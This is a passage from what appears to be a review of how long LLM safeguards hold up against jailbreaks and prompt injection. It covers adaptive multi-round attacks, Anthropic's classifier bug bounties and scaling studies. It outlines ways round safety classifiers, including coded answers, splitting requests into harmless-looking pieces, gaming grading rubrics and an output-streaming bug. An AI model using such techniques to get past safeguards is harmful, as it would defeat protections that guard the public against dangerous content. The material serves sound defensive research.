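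Franco did not model the output filters and monitoring of a commercial service, so the study presents its figures as results for the models alone. Classifiers may still have affected the results, because the models differed in how often they replied. In the TAP and PAP tests, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to 56%. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded about equally often on Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and somewhat more often on Fable 5.1 (12.1%).

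Franco treats the empty replies as the model declining to answer, but a provider's classifier could produce them too. TAP succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests with Opus 4.8 and 0.6% with Fable 5. In FAR.AI's test, Fable 5's system blocked every plain cybersecurity request before the model began to answer. Franco's study can't show how much of Fable 5's advantage came from the model itself.

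### How success grows with the number of rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures more directly what an attacker gains from each extra round. It uses 21 scenarios in which a model has a job to do, such as reviewing papers or answering support tickets, and an attacker tries to get it to leak a secret or make a wrong decision. Three models took turns as attacker and target, with five contests per scenario for each attacker-target pairing, or 945 in all. Each contest lasted up to 15 rounds and ended at the first success. The target began every round in a fresh session, while the attacker remembered all its earlier attempts and the target's replies.

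| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

(The abstract for the ICML 2026 conference gives slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The table uses the revised paper.)

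Attackers had succeeded in 11.4% of contests by round 15. If every round had the same 0.3% chance of success as the first, the figure would have been about 4.7%, and differences in difficulty between scenarios would lower it further. The actual figure was higher because the chance of success rose once the attacker had some feedback. Attackers won about 1.7% of the remaining contests per round in rounds 2 and 3. This rate fell to about 0.5% by rounds 11 to 15, probably because the easier contests were already over. The comparison with the first round is rough because that round had only three successes.

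A separate experiment gives better evidence that feedback makes the same number of attempts more effective. On three scenarios, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies, and in none when they could not.

Starting a new session for each attempt also helps the attacker. In another experiment, the success rate was 57% when the target had no record of earlier attempts and 31% when it did.

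Jain and colleagues then took 62 successful sequences of prompts from the adaptive attacks and replayed them unchanged, three times on each model. The sequences worked 67% of the time on the model they came from and 12% of the time on the other two. An old collection of successful attacks can therefore make a new model look safer than it is, because a real attacker would adapt to the new model. Results varied widely around the 12% average. Sequences found on GPT-5.4 worked 72% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while those found on Gemini worked 5% of the time on GPT-5.4.

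Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, allowed up to 100 attempts per request. Their search starts from earlier attempts that worked best and uses a judge's score from 0 to 5 to guide new ones. A 4 means a nearly complete harmful answer, and a 5 means one detailed enough for a beginner. They tested 50 requests on four open models. (The paper's "ASR@4" and "ASR@5" refer to these harm scores, not to four or five tries.)

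| Model | Score of 4 or 5 within 10 / 50 / 100 attempts | Score of 5 within 10 / 50 / 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% / 74% / 90% | 28% / 46% / 72% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% / 96% / 100% | 48% / 78% / 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% / 100% / 100% | 36% / 68% / 90% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% / 100% / 100% | 62% / 88% / 94% |

The definition of a successful attack can affect the results more than the choice of model. After 10 attempts, attacks on Llama 3.1 succeed for almost every request by the looser standard, but for just over a third by the stricter one.

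In Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' results for gpt-oss-120b, the share of requests with a score of 5 rose by 18 percentage points between 10 and 50 attempts, then by 26 points between 50 and 100. These results don't support their claim that attempts beyond about 50 bring limited benefit. The search was still making progress when the budget ran out, so the test doesn't show how many attempts this model can withstand.

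Franco's study suggests the opposite. About half of TAP's successes on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first of its three steps, although the breakdown's totals don't quite match the numbers of confirmed successes. A three-step search can't show what happens after 50 attempts, and TAP's first step already uses a rewritten request.

Neither Jain and colleagues nor Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues put a separate classifier in front of the models they attacked, so both sets of curves describe the models alone.

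An attacker can also develop an attack on one model and then use it on another. The company behind the second model doesn't see the attempts that led to the finished attack. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 of the most harmful attacks they had found on gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to commercial models. By the looser standard, 90% worked on GPT-4o mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

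### Developers' figures for 1, 10 and 100 tries

Some developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, give prompt-injection results for different numbers of tries. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on Opus 4.5 from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Success rates against competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

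If every try had an independent 4.7% chance of succeeding, the success rate would be 38% after ten tries and 99% after 100. The measured rate is close to 38% after ten tries but far below 99% after 100. As with the jailbreak results, repeated attempts seem to break only the easy cases.

VentureBeat reports figures from the Opus 4.6 card with and without added safeguards. The next table shows them alongside later figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

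| Test | What it measures | Tries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | Model | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | Model | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | Model with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | Model | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | Model | 15 | 5.5% |
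| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | Model | 15 | 2.0% |

Only the two Opus 4.6 results at 200 tries show the effect of adding safeguards to the model. The safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 78.6% to 57.1%, which doubled the share that failed. The comparison tests the safeguards together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a classifier.

The same model's result was 0% or 78.6% depending on whether it was coding or using a graphical interface. Results for different models come from different tests, so the fall from 63% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 exaggerates the improvement. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 is fairer, since the same test was used for both, with 15 tries.

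In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites the same card for a success rate of 0.41% in adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The implications depend on what the percentage counts. If 0.41% is a share of attempts, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, most scenarios would have withstood all 200 attempts.

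Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent, which uses websites on a person's behalf, reportedly never succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar ones. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that the success rate falls to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's own resistance with probes and Auto Mode. Auto Mode is a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that runs an automatic safety check instead of asking the user for permission. Cherny's claim is about the whole system, not a probe or classifier alone.

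*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios against Auto Mode ten times each and recorded no successes. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this setup, and it succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. If the firm's 720 runs were independent, they would put the success rate of the tested attacks below about 0.4%, but they would not limit the success rate of other attacks.

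### Gray Swan's competitions

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to make AI models break their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports the company's account of its first contest, in September 2024. Participants broke some open models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, though skilled participants could usually do it within about a day.

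Gray Swan's largest contest so far began in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Participants attack AI agents through prompt injection. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. The models on the public platform have safeguards switched on, so any successful attack there succeeds despite them.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models have become much more robust since 2024. He also said that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. So if a model lasts longer than its predecessors, that may be partly because it faced fewer capable attackers.

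## Tests with paid human red-teamers

Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its safety classifiers and has published how many hours or queries they used. The tests cover two generations of these classifiers, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Everyone in a test attacks the same classifiers with the same short list of harmful questions, so the results are easier to interpret than those of an open contest.

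The name comes from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out what the classifiers should block and allow. For the first generation, Sharma and colleagues used a language model that had not been trained to refuse to write requests and answers for each category in the rules. They then translated, reworded and disguised many of these examples and trained the classifiers on the results. Adding examples based on the rules about harmless content improved robustness by over 40%, probably because they taught the classifiers to distinguish harmful content from harmless content. A developer can change what a classifier blocks by rewriting the rules and retraining, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

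### Questions, grading and hours

Anthropic runs the bounty tests with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who find security flaws. Participants get eight or ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and try to find one method that makes the guarded model answer all of them. The reward rises with the number of questions the model answers.

A language model does most of the grading. Anthropic first collects several answers to each question from an unguarded model, one trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The points that these answers share become a rubric, and the grader counts how many of them appear in an attacker's answer. The answer passes if it gets at least half the average score of the unguarded answers. If those average 8 points out of 12, for example, the attacker needs 4. The grader checks only for the points in the rubric,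 so an answer could pass even if nobody could follow it.

Anthropic estimates hours from usage logs. It divides time into intervals of length d and counts a participant as working during any interval in which they sent at least one query:

total hours = d × number of active intervals

With five-minute intervals, someone who sends queries at 10:01, 10:03 and 10:32 counts as working for ten minutes. In the first test, Sharma and colleagues chose the interval length d whose estimates best matched the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. They note that people may overstate their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

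### The prototype

Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered rewards of up to $15,000 for attacking an unreleased system. The system guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an input classifier and an output classifier, both built from that model. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405, most of them after Claude 3 Opus scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

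The estimated effort was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000 hours", which is close to the low end of that interval.

Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 qualified. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, so nobody found a universal jailbreak by that standard. Nine reports contained such answers to more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as the unguarded model's answers, no report met the standard on more than five questions, and no participant met it on more than six across all their reports.

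The choice of questions had a large effect on the results. Only four reports met the half-detail standard on the hardest question, while more than 30 met it on the easiest. Red-teamers might well have found a universal jailbreak if the test had used ten questions like the easiest one.

One report did seem to answer everything, but it had exploited a software fault that let the system send the user up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. A test of the complete system should count such a break, because an attacker would not care whether the classifier or the surrounding software failed. The break is not evidence about the classifier itself.

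Many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Participants often replaced a dangerous question with a vaguer, harmless-sounding one, or got the model to write such a long answer that it happened to include many rubric points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attackers mostly exploited the grading rather than defeating the classifiers. This weakens the test, because people who could earn money by exploiting the rubric had less reason to look for attacks that gave real help.

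The more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. That rate made it unsellable, so its test result is weak evidence of how long a usable system would withstand attack.

To see how much each part contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the bounty prompts against different versions of the system:

| System | Replayed prompts that succeeded |
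|---|---|
| Model with no training to refuse | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| The same, with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training made little difference to the success rate, while the two classifiers together cut it by a factor of about 28. The rate was low even without safeguards because many participants changed the questions so much that the answers no longer matched the rubric. The comparison favours the classifiers somewhat, since participants wrote these prompts while attacking the full system and most had already failed against it.

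Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate what their result would mean for someone carrying out a long scientific project. They assume that a user succeeds at a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Their best red-teamer got full detail on six of the ten questions, so they give an attacker a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half detail:

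chance per step = 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

Over 50 steps, an unguarded user would succeed 0.95^50 = 7.7% of the time, and the attacker 0.77^50 = 0.0002% of the time, or about 36,000 times less often. Sharma and colleagues simulated this and report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. Small losses of detail compound over a long project, which explains why Anthropic cares so much about universal jailbreaks. But the calculation assumes that one failed step ends the project. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could notice the failure, ask again and continue. That would make the reduction much smaller.

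### The automated test of a later version

Sharma and colleagues then built a system that refused far fewer harmless requests. It covered only chemical weapons, used classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested it with 10,000 prompts that combined known jailbreak methods, keeping only those that worked on a model without safeguards.

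According to Anthropic's February 2025 post on the classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded on Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The standard for success was lower than in the bounty. An answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics in the unguarded answers, including at least two harmful ones, and pass a final check by a language model.

Someone who picked prompts at random from this collection would need about 23 on average to get one harmful answer. That is a small number, but no single disguise got the model to answer all ten questions.

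The output classifier also acted too late in 1.17% of the attempts, stopping the answer only after harmful information had reached the user.

False positives fell substantially. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Chemists would have been affected more, since the classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam benchmark and 26% of those in a harder, graduate-level one.

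No human red-teamers attacked this system in the automated test. Sharma and colleagues also used the improved training methods with the prototype's broader rules, and the resulting system had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. When they replayed the old bounty prompts against it, fewer succeeded than had against the prototype, but participants had designed those prompts to beat the prototype, which gave the new system an advantage.

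### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical-weapons content. The test had eight levels, with one question each. Participants immediately learned from an automated grader whether they had passed a level, and Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week.

The 339 participants had more than 300,000 interactions with the system over an estimated 3,700 hours. Anthropic's chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count apparently excludes anyone who tried but never passed a question.

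Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four methods, found by a team of two, to be a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and change the method considerably for some other questions. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a universal jailbreak as a technique that consistently gets past the defences with a single input, which is a stricter standard than getting every answer by any means.

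On average, one participant or team passed all the levels for every 75,000 interactions, or every 925 hours. None did so in the first five days and four did in the next two, so a forecast made after five days would have been based on zero successes. By then, participants had had time to learn what worked, and on the third day Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 for the first full pass and $20,000 for the first with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

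The grader made some mistakes. It refused to mark about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for one question, although most people got around this by resubmitting. Anthropic calculates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome with better grading. Anthropic also regraded submissions from the two participants who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

Anthropic points out that the red-teamers had an easier task than real attackers would. Someone who wanted a chemical weapon would have no grader and would have to try the instructions to learn whether they were correct. In practice, Anthropic could also investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and retrain the classifiers when someone found a weakness.

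The three tests concern different systems and measure different things:

| | Prototype bounty | Automated test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants | 10,000 fixed prompts | 339 participants |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | None | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
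| Main result | No universal jailbreak | Success cut from 86% to 4.4% | Four full passes, one universal jailbreak |
| Harmless traffic refused | About 44% of all traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Not published |

Later summaries sometimes mix up the two systems. In its 2026 post about the next generation, Anthropic writes that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak. That matches the result of the public demonstration, while the earlier bounty on the prototype found none. A claim that the classifiers withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming and refused only 0.38% more traffic also combines two systems, because the system that withstood the red-teaming refused 44% of traffic.

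### The second generation

In another bounty program, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against an updated classifier system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). In May 2025, participants moved on to Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham and colleagues report results for four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their "last generation" system has separate input and output classifiers, like the systems from early 2025, but is a later build that refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Participants got past it by eliciting coded answers and by splitting a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless. Cunningham and colleagues designed the exchange classifier to catch both methods.

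The next version made this practical with a cascade of a small and a large exchange classifier, which needs 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving comes from the newer, better-optimised large classifier, which by itself reduced computation to a third. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of the cascade's computation because it has to read all the traffic.

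The production version therefore replaces the small classifier with a probe. Training a probe to judge an answer as it grows is awkward, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. If an exchange starts harmlessly and turns harmful later, ordinary training pushes the probe to raise its score from the beginning. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token t a weight:

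wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) ÷ Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's smoothed score at that token, before conversion to a probability, and the sum runs over all scored tokens. The constant τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. Training barely penalises a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, because that score gets almost no weight. It penalises false alarms heavily, since a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a lot of weight.

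The second stage is a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The weighted score for an escalated exchange is 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier), where z is the logit, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), of each estimated probability of harm p. If the probe estimates 90% and the classifier 20%, their logits are 2.20 and −1.39. The weighted score is then 0.58, which corresponds to a probability of about 64%.

The combination helps because the two parts make different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe and the classifier differed more in which exchanges they ranked as most suspicious than two ordinary classifiers did. The probe and classifier together missed fewer attacks than either one alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison using the same attacks they tested it on, which tends to make a combination look better than it is, but equal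 weights did almost as well.

The next table shows computation relative to the last-generation classifiers.

| System | Guarded model | Relative computation | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

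All four refuse so little traffic that a company could deploy them, so their results under attack are much more informative than the prototype's. The production version costs less than the cascade but refuses slightly more traffic.

### Serious breaks per thousand queries

Cunningham and colleagues compare the systems by their vulnerability discovery rate, which is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand red-teaming queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

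With so few vulnerabilities, chance could explain much of the difference between systems. If successful attacks turn up independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here k is the number of discoveries and λ is the expected number. A 95% interval for λ runs from the value that gives k or more discoveries a 2.5% chance to the value that gives k or fewer a 2.5% chance. For one discovery, the limits are 0.025 and 5.57. The production version received 198,000 queries, so the interval is 0.0001 to 0.028 discoveries per thousand queries.

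| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, so the counts alone do not establish that the production version is the hardest to break, or even that it is harder to break than the last generation. At the last generation's measured rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. If the measured rates were the true rates, a test would need roughly 900,000 queries on each of these two systems to have an 80% chance of showing a clear difference.

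The evidence for the three newer systems is somewhat better when they are pooled. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the last-generation system had 13 in 695,000. If all four systems had the same underlying rate, the last-generation system would have 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities about 4.5% of the time. This supports Cunningham and colleagues' view that reading the prompt and answer together helps, provided that the tests were otherwise alike.

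The Poisson intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every discovery as independent. One skilled participant may find several vulnerabilities, or several people may use versions of the same idea. The number of queries can also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. From the cascade onwards, Anthropic gave participants access that did not use up credits. They may have sent more queries as a result, which would lower the discovery rate even if the system were no harder to break.

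Participants found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, but most of those queries came from people who found nothing, so an attacker would not necessarily need that many. The production version received about 114 queries per estimated hour, and the participant who broke it reported 30 hours of work, which would be about 3,400 queries at the average pace. This figure is very rough, because the 30 hours may include time spent thinking or writing code, while the estimated hours, which come from logs, count only intervals with a query.

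The discovery times are hard to compare as well:

- On the last generation, four attacks answered all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They took 27 hours on average.
- The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours.
- The five vulnerabilities in the cascade took 33 hours on average.
- The single vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours.

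Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fastest break of every other system took less than 30 hours. The exchange classifier's second vulnerability therefore took less than 30 hours to find, although its universal jailbreak took 100. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even when the systems are equally hard to break, so Cunningham and colleagues prefer the rate per query as their main measure.

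### Differences between the tests

The guarded model changed from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the switch to Opus 4 had little effect on their comparison, because Sharma and colleagues found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. The replayed bounty prompts support this finding for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a newer model may refuse more on its own or be better at following complicated disguised requests.

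Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions when it tested the cascade and the production version. This could matter a lot, because red-teamers got past the prototype on its easiest question more than seven times as often as on its hardest. If the new questions were harder than the ones they replaced, the newer systems would look more robust than they are.

The top reward rose to $35,000. Anthropic paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, and it added 5% for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail an unguarded model would give. These changes gave people more reason to look for a universal jailbreak, but they also gave someone with six answers out of eight more reason to keep working and less reason to submit. Because an attack with six answers counts as a high-risk vulnerability, the new rewards could have raised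 or lowered the number of high-risk vulnerabilities reported.

The standard for a universal jailbreak varies too. For the production version, Cunningham and colleagues say that no attack answered all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They make a weaker claim for the cascade, that no attack in the bounty answered all eight in detail similar to an unguarded model's.

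According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's participants had sent 569,000 queries to that system without finding a universal jailbreak at the full-detail standard, so their failure did not carry over to better-equipped attackers. No comparable result is known for the production version, and its clean record in 1,736 hours may not hold against such attackers either.

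### What participants are told and paid

How organisers describe a task can also change what red-teamers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and 190 used automated attackers. The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including how they defined harm, whether they gave examples, how much time they allowed and what reward they offered.

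They then used simulated attackers to measure the effect of some of these differences. They took five instruction texts from real exercises, including ones by Anthropic and Gray Swan, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An open model wrote 100 attacks for each version, and the adaptive attack PAIR refined them against five open models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

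| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Examples: included / not included | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definition of harm: included / not included | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm to look for: broad / narrower / one specific case | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The difference for examples is the largest, but only some of the five original texts had examples, and something else about those texts may have caused it. The same applies to definitions. Feffer and colleagues controlled how specifically the instructions named the harm, so that result is firmer, although the average differences are small.

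Some differences were larger for individual models. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, compared with about 5% when they named a more specific kind of physical harm. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals. A broad instruction may also have let attackers choose a milder target, in which case the higher success rate would not mean that more dangerous information got out.

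On average, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by about 1.31. The main patterns also appeared when a leading commercial model replaced the attacker or the target. The experiment shows that instructions can change a result, but it can't be used to correct the figures from Anthropic's bounties, because no people took part and none of the targets had a separate classifier.

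From the cascade onwards, Anthropic gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, and Cunningham and colleagues found that this improved the submissions. If examples help people as they seemed to help the simulated attackers, the newer systems faced better-prepared attackers, and the fall in the discovery rate understates the improvement. The new questions and rewards may have had the opposite effect. Because every bounty used questions about weapons, none of these results measures how well the same design would block requests about other topics, such as cyberattacks. Feffer and colleagues argue more generally that a red-teaming exercise can't rule out harms that participants weren't asked to find.

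The published payments give some idea of what the attackers had to gain, though the tests did not examine the effect of incentives. Anthropic paid $95,000 for the prototype test, or about $20 per estimated hour, including almost $3,000 for surveys. The public demonstration paid about $15 per hour, all of it to the four winners. Participants also had little reason to improve an attack once it had passed the rubric. In the prototype test, an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded one to earn a reward. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that people might find stronger attacks with better incentives.

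Other researchers pay red-teamers for their time. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of prompt injection, hired seven experts through a specialist company for a total of 144 hours, for about $20,000, or roughly $139 per hour. The experts submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model. That success rate can't be compared with Anthropic's because the task, the targets and the definition of success differed. But a professional who can earn that much has little reason to spend 30 hours on a bounty that will probably pay nothing, so some of the most capable attackers may never have tried to break Anthropic's classifiers in these tests.

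## Whether size and adversarial training make a classifier harder to break

Adversarial training means attacking a classifier during its training and teaching it the right answer on the inputs that fooled it. Anthropic did something similar after the bypass of Fable 5, when it trained a new classifier against the reported technique. A developer can also use a larger classifier, in the hope that it will recognize more disguised attacks. Researchers have measured how much each change increases an attacker's effort, though mostly on small classifiers with simple tasks.

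Automated attacks on text classifiers are older than chatbots. HotFlip, from 2018, used a classifier's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) points out that GCG relies on the same idea. TextFooler, from 2019, swapped words for near-synonyms until the classifier's output changed, and its developers already reported the average number of queries per text.

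### Minutes per successful attack

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how long people took to fool a classifier before and after adversarial training. The classifier had 304 million parameters and screened sentences that a language model proposed as continuations of short story excerpts. It had to reject any sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character. The researchers chose this task partly because non-experts can easily recognise a failure.

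The first version learned from 166,210 labelled examples, mostly harmless. Ziegler and colleagues then carried out three rounds of attacks and trained a new version after each:

1. Contractors wrote passages that they considered injurious but that the classifier scored as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased such passages, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted.
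3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements. This gave 4,904 examples.

People then labelled all of these and judged only 46%, 21% and 62% of them injurious. Each new version trained on as many examples as the first, with new examples replacing randomly chosen old ones, so a larger training set can't explain the results. The table gives the average time per successful attack, with 95% intervals.

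| Contractors | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, but the tool offset most of that increase. Contractors with the tool broke the final classifier in 26 minutes, while those without it took 20 minutes to break the first one. Both groups could see the classifier's score.

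The improvement did not show up on new examples that nobody had written as attacks. Of 100,033 such examples, 2,447 were injurious, and the first and final classifiers each missed 2 of them. Ziegler and colleagues got so few misses by setting very strict thresholds, at which both classifiers rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. A story generator can replace a rejected sentence with another, but few users would tolerate a chatbot that blocked a quarter of their harmless requests.

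The contractors' times don't show how long a more skilled attacker would need. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the more robust classifiers, while the researchers found more blatant failures with the same tool. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that adversarial training had left old weaknesses in place rather than created new ones.

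### Larger classifiers without adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of size from that of adversarial training. They built classifiers from two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most of the six tasks were simple, such as detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive or checking whether two passwords matched. The two hardest were picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations and picking the more harmless.

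Every attack added a short string of tokens to the text. The weakest tried random strings, and the strongest was GCG. A third attack, BEAST, built its string one token at a time without gradients. Howe and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) as the share of texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

Size alone made classifiers harder to break on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to break than one with 124 million. Size made no difference to Pythia's robustness when the task was comparing the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

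Even where size helps, it is an inefficient defence. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), a talk by one of Howe's co-authors on the earlier Pythia results, gives spam as an example. The attack success rate fell from about 90% to about 10% across the full range of model sizes, a roughly thousandfold increase in parameters.

Howe and colleagues found a steadier trend when they attacked Qwen2.5 chat models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. Each larger model was harder to break than the one before. They think this is because the chat models had already been through safety training, and larger models learn more from each safety training example.

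### How success grows with the attacker's computation

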